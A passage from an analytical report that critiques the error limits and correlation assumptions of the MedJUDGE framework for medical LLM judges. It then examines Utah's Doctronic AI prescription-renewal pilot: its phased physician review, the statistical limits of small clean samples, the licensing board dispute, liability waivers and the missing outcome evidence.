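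For *r* = 0.6, θ is 1.5 and the result is 7.8%. All three judges would miss about 78 of every 1,000 overdoses, compared with three if the judges were independent.

| Event, with three judges and *p* = 0.15 | Independent errors | MedJUDGE's equation, *r* = 0.6 | Beta-binomial, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one judge is wrong | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| The majority is wrong | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.141 |
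| All three are wrong | 0.003 | None | 0.078 |

The middle row shows that the correlation alone doesn't determine how much a vote helps. Under Equation 4, the judges in effect vote identically on 60% of cases and independently on the rest. Under the beta-binomial model with the same correlation, voting is hardly better than using a single judge. So a hospital would have to measure how its own judges' errors overlap.

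MedJUDGE's remedy of using judges from several families is reasonable, but the gain may be small. Ghafouri combined six judges from three families. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the combination scored about 0.85 at telling faulty runs from correct ones, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. A majority of the judges detected 87% of the planted errors. Adding a program that checked fixed rules against the full patient record raised this to 97%. The program caught every wrong dose and every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong drug or test codes, which the judges were good at finding. The experiment couldn't measure the program's false alarms, because Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct runs. Still, for medication safety, adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another language model.

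In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also give reason to doubt that combining judges will help much. They compared LLM judges from three companies with two models that choose among fixed answers without writing text. On nine human-labelled datasets, one of them medical, no panel was significantly more accurate than its best member.

### Where 0.15 and 0.6 come from

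Li and colleagues base *p* = 0.15 on intraclass correlations of 0.82–0.93 for structured tasks, but an intraclass correlation can't be converted into a share of correct verdicts. If a judge scored every summary one point below the physicians, the version of the statistic that measures consistency would be a perfect 1, even though the judge matched none of their scores.

LLM judges' error rates can be well above 15%. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three inexpensive judges from 2026 agreed with the majority of physicians on 70–80% of HealthBench criteria. That gives a *p* of 0.20 to 0.30, which is low enough for tier A but at least twice the limit for tier B.

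The value of 0.6 for *r* comes from a misreading of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The 60% in that paper is how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong, averaged over a set of 71 models. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have given 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the average was 42%.

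These figures measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but the equations require the rate at which both are wrong. If the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", two wrong judges always give the same answer, so the measured rate would be 100% however independent the judges were.

The same study does report an actual correlation, from a task in which twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models, the deviations from a human's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, so 0.6 isn't an absurd guess. But the result may not apply to prescriptions, and part of the correlation may reflect quirks in the human ratings, since the study compared every model with the same ones.

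*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) defines *r*, the quantity that the equations require, as the Pearson correlation between two judges' errors, with each verdict scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports this correlation for nine LLM judges on a labelling task, with an average of 0.39 and a range of 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

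Both papers convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and three with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4. The formula behind these figures is for averaging scores, so it is only a rough guide to voting.

There is little evidence on *r* for medical verdicts. On HealthBench, the three LLM judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study repeated 44% of one text-free model's most confident mistakes, compared with an expected 25%. If the same were true of all its mistakes, the correlation would be roughly 0.26. But the sample is small, and only one judge in each pair is an LLM.

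The choice of the correlation *r* can decide whether a system passes. With *p* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.39, Equation 4 gives a majority vote an error rate of 0.096, just within tier B's limit of 0.10. With *r* = 0.6, the error rate is 0.114, which exceeds the limit. Under the beta-binomial model, the vote fails even at *r* = 0.39, with an error rate of 0.126.

### How accurate each judge would have to be

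MedJUDGE recommends chaining no more than three judges, with each handling a different part of the assessment. At *p* = 0.15, a chain of three has an error rate of 0.39 by Equation 1, which exceeds even tier A's limit, so a hospital could follow this advice and still fail every tier. Li and colleagues point this out. The cap on length and the error limit are separate requirements, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the cap offers little protection on its own.

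Working backwards from the limits gives the accuracy that each judge would need:

| Tier | Error limit | One judge | Each of three in a chain | Each of three in a vote, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 70% | 88.8% | 67.0% |
| B | 0.10 | 90% | 96.5% | 86.6% |
| C | 0.05 | 95% | 98.3% | 92.7% |

The figures for the chain assume independent errors, and those for the vote use Equation 4. MedJUDGE recommends dividing the medication-safety judge's work among several agents, but if three agents each check a different aspect, each must be right more than 98% of the time.

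Equation 1 also treats all mistakes alike. In the example with three GPT-4 judges, a wrong verdict on clarity adds as much to the system's error as a wrong verdict on medication safety. A hospital could bring its chain within the limit by removing the clarity judge, without making any prescription safer.

### Physicians would fail tier C

The tier A limit is meant to reflect how often physicians disagree. Li and colleagues took the highest macro F1 between groups of physicians on HealthBench, 0.730, subtracted it from 1 to get 0.27, and set the limit at 0.30. But macro F1 isn't an agreement rate, and the lowest value in the same range, 0.569, would have given 0.43. The limits for tiers B and C, 0.10 and 0.05, are tighter to reflect the higher risk, but the paper gives no calculation for them.

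HealthBench does measure disagreement directly, and physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. If a physician's disagreement with a colleague counted as an error, physicians would pass tier A but fail tiers B and C. Borgohain and Mariathas found a split in 25.8% of cases on criteria about when to refer someone to emergency care, where mistakes can be dangerous. They also cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' readings were concordant only 75.3% of the time, and 48% for borderline abnormalities.

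A perfect judge would have the same problem, because when two physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, any verdict contradicts one of them. Physicians split in 22.5% of cases, so even a perfect judge would disagree with a randomly chosen physician about 11% of the time. That rate exceeds tier B's limit of 10% and tier C's limit of 5%, and better technology could not lower it.

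A hospital could avoid this by comparing the judge with a panel's agreed verdict. Li and colleagues recommend such panels, modelled on the meetings where cancer specialists discuss a case, and recommend reporting lasting disagreement as uncertainty. But to measure *p*, they ask only for cases "labelled" by experts and don't specify whether one expert or a panel should decide. For difficult tasks, that choice could matter more than which model the hospital uses.

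Tier C is demanding even for narrower tasks. The Mayo Clinic's judge gave a wrong verdict on 85 of 1,285 exchanges, or 6.6%, so it would meet tier B's limit but not tier C's. The eye-screening software that the FDA authorised to work without a doctor was wrong about roughly one patient in ten, about twice the tier C limit. Prescriptions may well need a stricter standard, but that is a reason to set a limit for each task rather than one for the whole tier.

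### Missed errors and false alarms

An overall error rate combines two very different mistakes, missed dangers and false alarms. How much each contributes depends on what share of the cases are faulty.

Ghafouri's experiment lets us see the effect on tier C's limit. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs of the agent and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold change in dose or an order for the wrong patient. Six open-weight models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. The last three columns below show the models' results applied to groups of actions in which 1%, 5% or 50% contain an error.

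| Judge | Errors caught | False alarms | Wrong verdicts, 1% faulty | Wrong verdicts, 5% faulty | Wrong verdicts, half faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 5.1% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 13.9% | 13.5% | 9.0% |

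Errors should be rare in a working hospital, and when they are, the 5% limit favors judges that seldom flag errors. The judge with the lowest error rate, gpt-oss 20B, missed 29% of the planted errors. MedGemma also meets the limit, although it approved four of the nine prescriptions with a tenfold overdose. The other five judges caught all nine, but three of them exceed the limit.

When half the cases in the test set are faulty, none of the six judges meets the tier C limit, and their ranking changes. MedJUDGE doesn't specify what share of test cases should be faulty, so a hospital could pass or fail the same judge by choosing different cases.

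MedJUDGE's other requirements might still stop MedGemma. The severity test uses known errors, and a tier C system would combine several models. But MedJUDGE sets no maximum for missed overdoses, so whoever reviewed the results would decide whether MedGemma had missed too many.

Separate limits would work better, one on the share of dangerous errors the judge misses and another on false alarms at the rate of errors expected in practice. For the medication-safety judge, the limit on missed tenfold overdoses should be very low, and the hospital could tolerate more false alarms to achieve it. Nine overdoses would be far too few for such a test, because a judge that caught all nine could still have a true detection rate as low as 72%, at the 95% confidence level. Ghafouri's severity ratings also came from fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed.

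### Starting points that nobody has calibrated

Li and colleagues call their error limits "preliminary framework anchors" and describe every requirement as a hypothesis to test. They say the values need calibration on different clinical tasks and at different institutions. They also describe *r* = 0.6 as a plausible worst case for judges from the same family.

This is a fair answer to many of the objections. Anyone can correct the arithmetic in Equation 3, and a hospital can replace 0.15 and 0.6 with measurements from its own judges. MedJUDGE's audit already requires those measurements for tiers B and C. A team could also find out whether 5% is the right tolerance for changes in order.

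Calibration would not fix every problem, because some concern what MedJUDGE measures. A more accurate *p* would still combine missed overdoses with false alarms, and a better estimate of *r* would still make closely related judges look safer in a chain. MedJUDGE would also still lack a gate between warning a doctor and acting without a doctor's involvement. Fixing these problems would require changes to the framework itself, though none of them looks especially difficult.

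As of December 2026, MedJUDGE seems to have no revised version or published trial. *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications*, a later review, describes the framework and notes that it lacks validation in real clinical settings. In a November experiment, Ghafouri tested the kind of judge that tier C is meant for, but cited the Pittsburgh paper only for the gaps it found in earlier research and did not apply its tiers or limits.

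## When the steps are written down, what else stands in the way?

Utah's agreement with the company Doctronic sets out the steps by which the company's chatbot can take over decisions about renewing patients' prescriptions. Six months after launch, the chatbot was still on the first step, in which physicians approve every renewal. In later steps, physicians would check renewals after they have gone out, and finally check only a sample.

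The chatbot makes a medical decision itself instead of assessing another system's output, so it is not an LLM judge. The pilot is still relevant to the Pittsburgh explanation. If missing criteria are what keep medical AI from taking on more responsibility, a system with written steps should advance fairly quickly.

In Utah, the main obstacles seem to be limited evidence and a dispute over who may approve a prescription. Uncertainty about liability did not prevent the launch, and there is little evidence on whether payment is an obstacle. Utah is an imperfect test, though, because its written steps specify how many patients' renewals physicians must review but not how often the AI must be right.

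### How the pilot works

The chatbot confirms a patient's identity, asks about their prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the service costs $4 and covers about 190 drugs, including ones for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

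State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah has an AI office that can offer companies temporary exemptions, but only together with the agency that regulates the field, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

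| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Nonalgorithmic describes a stricter rule than the agreement's, with 250 and then 1,000 requests counted separately for each class of medicines. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so physicians would have to check at least 2,250 requests in advance to get every class through phase one. The state may have tightened the rule after signing, since the director of its AI office can amend the plan in writing.

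### A count without a pass mark

Under either version, the written condition for moving to the next phase is a number of cases. The agreement lists "benchmarks", such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but gives no required value for any of them. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that the pilot must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but it gave no figure either. If physicians agreed with the AI 85% of the time, nobody outside the state government could tell whether the pilot had met the benchmark.

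The agreement also has no trigger that would return the AI from phase two to phase one. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. The state can also end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but officials might hesitate to cancel the whole pilot over a modest drop in accuracy. Automatic demotion, which some staged-autonomy proposals include, would be easier to apply.

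In a part of the agreement that has attracted much less attention, Doctronic promises that an "LLM as a judge" will automatically check every conversation with a patient for quality and safety. The agreement doesn't specify what happens to the verdicts, so this judge could be in an evaluation role or a live one. None of the phases applies to it, and Doctronic doesn't have to report how many errors the judge misses.

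Yet an LLM judge can gain responsibility without anybody deciding that it is ready, because its role grows as physicians review fewer cases. In phase one, a physician also reviews every case the judge reviews. In phase three, 90–95% of renewals would have no physician review, and the judge would be the main check on those conversations, although a pharmacist would still see the prescriptions.

### What 250 clean renewals can show

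Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely makes serious errors may simply have been lucky. If each renewal has the same probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

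When *n* is large, the result is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*.

| Renewals with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if phase one produced no serious errors, the true rate could therefore be as high as 12 per 1,000 renewals. A system that averages one serious error per 250 renewals would have a 37% chance of making none in phase one. A phase two with no serious errors would lower the limit to 3 per 1,000, but physicians would be checking prescriptions that had already gone out.

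Even these limits are optimistic, because the rule of three assumes that every renewal carries the same risk. Renewing vitamin D is much safer than renewing a blood thinner. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, each drug would average little more than one patient, and most patients might take common, fairly safe drugs. If only ten took a blood thinner, a perfect record on those ten would still leave an upper limit of 26% for blood thinners. This is a good reason to count each class of drugs separately, as Nonalgorithmic describes.

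The rule is also valid only if errors are independent. But one fault in the software, such as an overlooked drug interaction, could cause the same error for every patient who takes those two drugs. If none of the first 250 patients takes both, the error will not appear.

The 1.2% limit after 250 clean renewals also assumes that physicians notice every error. If they catch only 80% of them, the limit rises to 1.5%. It also assumes that the software stays the same, but Doctronic plans to keep improving its AI with feedback from clinical outcomes, and the agreement doesn't require the count to restart after an update.

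In phase three, physicians would be slow to find rare errors. Suppose the AI makes one serious error a month. If physicians review a random 5% of renewals, they have a 54% chance of missing all twelve errors in a year. With a 10% sample, the chance is 28%.

### Results so far

The main evidence in Doctronic's proposal was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from renewing a prescription. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, noted that there was little information about the system's performance, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

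About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the AI and a physician disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state considered them unlikely to harm typical users.

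The state then published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*).

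At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. In phase one, a physician can stop those 65 before they reach the pharmacy, but in phase two they would be sent before a physician reviewed them. Many might be harmless, for instance if the physician only preferred a shorter supply, but an agreement rate doesn't distinguish these from dangerous ones. Escalations also weaken the evidence from phase one by leaving fewer renewals to check. If the first 250 patients made one request each, the AI would recommend only about 180 renewals, and even a perfect record on those would leave an upper limit of 1.7% on the error rate.

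Doctronic has quoted a higher agreement rate of 97%, but this apparently counts the AI as correct if either of two reviewing physicians agreed with it. That standard is lenient because it can accept a decision that one of the physicians considered wrong.

Later figures are less encouraging. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter at most. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, which Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them in October 2026. They don't necessarily contradict the earlier 72%, since the October figure may include people who gave up or failed the identity check, while the earlier one may cover only cases that the AI fully assessed.

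Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. The rate would be 2.2% (95% confidence interval 1.2–3.7%) if they had reviewed 600 renewals, and 0.6% (0.3–1.0%) if they had reviewed all 2,317 requests. These concerns aren't injuries, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. But they are probably a better measure of the AI's mistakes than reported adverse events, because a patient harmed by an unsuitable drug may never connect the harm with the renewal.

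All these figures come from the company. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing them for the state.

#### Which phase is the pilot in?

The pilot was still in phase one in July 2026, when Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that physicians reviewed every renewal and that Doctronic expected to fully automate them soon. There seems to be no public confirmation that it has.

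The October data suggest that the AI had not reached phase three by the end of September. Phases one and two require 1,250 patients in total, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals. It could have reached phase three only if the state also counted requests that it didn't complete.

The agreement was due to expire in late October 2026, but the state could extend it once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open in mid-November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

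### Who may approve a prescription?

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members sent a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a clinician has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that reassessment, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

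The state refused the next day. Officials said a physician was reviewing every renewal, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. They said several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the agreement included many of their suggestions. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals, but noted that the board's role is advisory. According to Perrone, a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them physicians, oversees the pilot.

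The state's reply is a good answer to the claim that the pilot had to stop immediately, but a weaker one to the board's main concern about what will happen when physicians no longer review each renewal. The American College of Physicians raised the same concern in a letter to the board's chair, and argued that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the AI can safely work alone.

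But the board compares the AI with an ideal that ordinary care often fails to meet. In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Doctronic has told critics that the status quo is the biggest risk, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. Nobody has yet compared the AI's error rate with the error rates of these existing ways to get a refill, so neither side can show that the AI is safer or more dangerous.

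Professional authority is a plausible reason for slow progress outside Utah. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that most states' laws assume the prescriber is a licensed human, and that some states have begun to legislate to keep it that way. A company in such a state could have excellent safety criteria and still be unable to start. Federal law is also an obstacle in principle, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah.

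Even experts who favor AI prescribing disagree with Utah's approach. Eric Bressman, who co-wrote the proposal to license AI like clinicians, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. He wants AI to first meet standards as rigorous as those for physicians. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook. His objection concerns both missing criteria and professional authority. The two are hard to separate because a profession that controls a task usually also decides what counts as competence in it.

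These laws matter for LLM judges mostly at the last step. A judge that warns a doctor about a missing penicillin allergy leaves the decision with the doctor, so prescribing laws hardly affect it. They would affect a judge that approved another AI system's prescriptions without a doctor's signature. Professional authority could therefore help explain why judges don't replace clinicians' approval, but not why so few warn clinicians.

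### What the system can't see

The pharmacy database records which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably include blood tests, new diagnoses, or a hospital note that a doctor has stopped a drug. Nonalgorithmic quotes Jaiswal and colleagues as saying that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Their August 2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* notes that public documents don't show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes.

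Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes and a recent blood test shows that their kidneys are failing. The patient may not know the result or think to mention it. The chatbot finds a valid prescription and no reported symptoms, so it recommends renewal. The reviewing physician may agree if they see only the chatbot's conversation and the pharmacy data. This shared error would count towards the 91%.

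In its May memorandum, the state's AI office considered whether to require access to the patient's medical record or a free video appointment, encourage these but let patients decline, or leave the rules unchanged. It recommended encouraging them and having Doctronic record patients' reasons for declining.

The office had a reasonable case. It cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people who most need an easier way to renew. It also argued that emergency departments, telehealth companies and pharmacists often work without a full record. But it conceded that this comparison has limits, because an emergency physician can examine the patient and a pharmacist may know them. It accepted that a full record helps most with long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers.

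Its claim that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring is harder to defend. The list attached to the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug, both of which require blood tests for safe use, as Nonalgorithmic points out. The memorandum itself proposes new laboratory requirements for several other drugs on the list:

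- **Flecainide**, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, should come off the list.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which reduce clotting, should require questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician visit at about day 90 and then twice a year, and current laboratory values on file.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood-pressure drug, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.
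- **Steroids** such as prednisone should have no automatic renewal for short courses, and regular physician visits for long-term use.

These criteria are much more precise than anything in the three phases. The office issued them 16 days after the board's letter, in response to concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public. It may have started work on them earlier, but the speed suggests that safety criteria are not especially hard to write once clinicians have identified a specific danger. The pilot had already been running for four months by then, so the lack of these criteria had not stopped it from starting.

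### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

When a physician renews the wrong drug, the patient can complain to a licensing board or sue, and the physician normally has malpractice insurance. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that responsibility for an automated renewal is spread across the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy, and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

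The agreement removes part of the usual accountability. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows the contract. The licensing division also will not take action over a renewal against the clinician named on the prescription if that clinician only relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. After phase one, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a clinician who never saw the case and would face no discipline.

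Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The cap would be $200 for a patient who pays $4 a month for one drug, since six months of fees would total $24.

In May, the state's AI office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and exempt renewals under the pilot from both the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship. The office reasoned that the company was in practice exercising clinical judgment. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described such terms, along with a requirement for individual arbitration. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance, so a patient who won a claim might well be able to collect.

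Without the waivers, a company could not legally test the system. Mello criticized the missing evidence but wrote that the pilot deserved careful analysis instead of outright dismissal. Even so, a pilot meant to show whether AI can safely do a physician's job should probably leave patients with at least the protection they would have had with a physician.

Liability explains less of the slow progress than it might seem to. Doctronic launched while liability was unresolved, and it tried to pass much of the risk to patients through its terms. A hospital is less free to do that, and without a state waiver its own physicians would usually sign the prescriptions. Liability is therefore more likely to hold back hospitals than start-ups.

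Concern about liability could also keep LLM judges in evaluation roles. If a judge warns that a summary omits a penicillin allergy and the doctor ignores the warning, the hospital has a written record that someone could use in court. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians often followed red alerts only partly or not at all. A cautious hospital lawyer might therefore prefer a judge whose verdicts appear only in a monthly report. This is plausible, but finding out how often it happens would require interviews with hospitals.

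### Can anyone afford the review?

Doctronic has a financial reason to leave phase one. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, a two-minute review uses up the entire $4 fee, leaving nothing for identity checks or software. The free video appointment in the state's May proposal would cost the company more, since it normally charges $39 for one. If physicians reviewed only 5–10% of renewals, the average review cost per renewal would fall to between 20 and 40 cents.

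So the price makes sense mainly for a system that works without physician review. This is a reason for someone other than the company to decide when that review can stop, though it doesn't mean the company would cut corners.

The running cost of LLM judges is unlikely to be the obstacle. Croxford and colleagues' judge cost about five cents per summary, and AI Consult about four cents per patient. Validation is far more expensive, with nearly 200 hours of physician time needed to test a judge on rare errors. A hospital doesn't collect a fee each time a judge checks a discharge summary, so it would have to pay for validation out of its budget or expected savings. This lack of payment could well be why few hospitals run such tests, but the Utah pilot doesn't test that explanation.

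### No evidence yet that patients do better

When Utah launched the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) suggested that it could improve care outcomes. This is plausible because easier renewals might help some people keep taking their medicines, and the AI office's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take theirs as prescribed.

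But about three months into the pilot, the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about convenience, languages and round-the-clock access. It had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety was better established. The state plans to collect much of the evidence about patients after physicians step back, but critics want it before then.

The agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group either. If patients who use the chatbot take their medicines more regularly, the reason could be that organised people are more likely to use it. The office mentions this self-selection as an unknown. A fairer test would randomly offer some patients the chatbot and others a quick renewal by a physician, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

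Rare harms would take far longer to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that serious harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 renewals would require about 30,000 renewals with no serious harm. At fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, that would take more than 37 years. The service could grow quickly if it entered phase three, but physicians would then review only a small share of cases.

The lack of outcome data therefore looks like the most serious of the four obstacles in Utah, because it also makes the other three harder to remove. Better data could persuade the medical board, help insurers price the risk, and give the state a basis for a pass mark. The problem is harder for LLM judges, because a renewal leads directly to a drug that a patient takes, whereas a judge affects the patient only if it catches an error, someone responds, and the error would otherwise have caused harm.

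In October 2026, Utah announced new pilots that include prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One AI system may now issue a patient's first acne prescription, which Doctronic's agreement does not allow, but doctors must review every case (KLIF, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

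The state has so far been quicker to give AI new tasks under review than to remove the review. Outside evaluators could improve the evidence considerably. But results from one pilot transfer poorly to another with different software and drugs, so each new system will have to be tested on its own patients, with its results counted separately.
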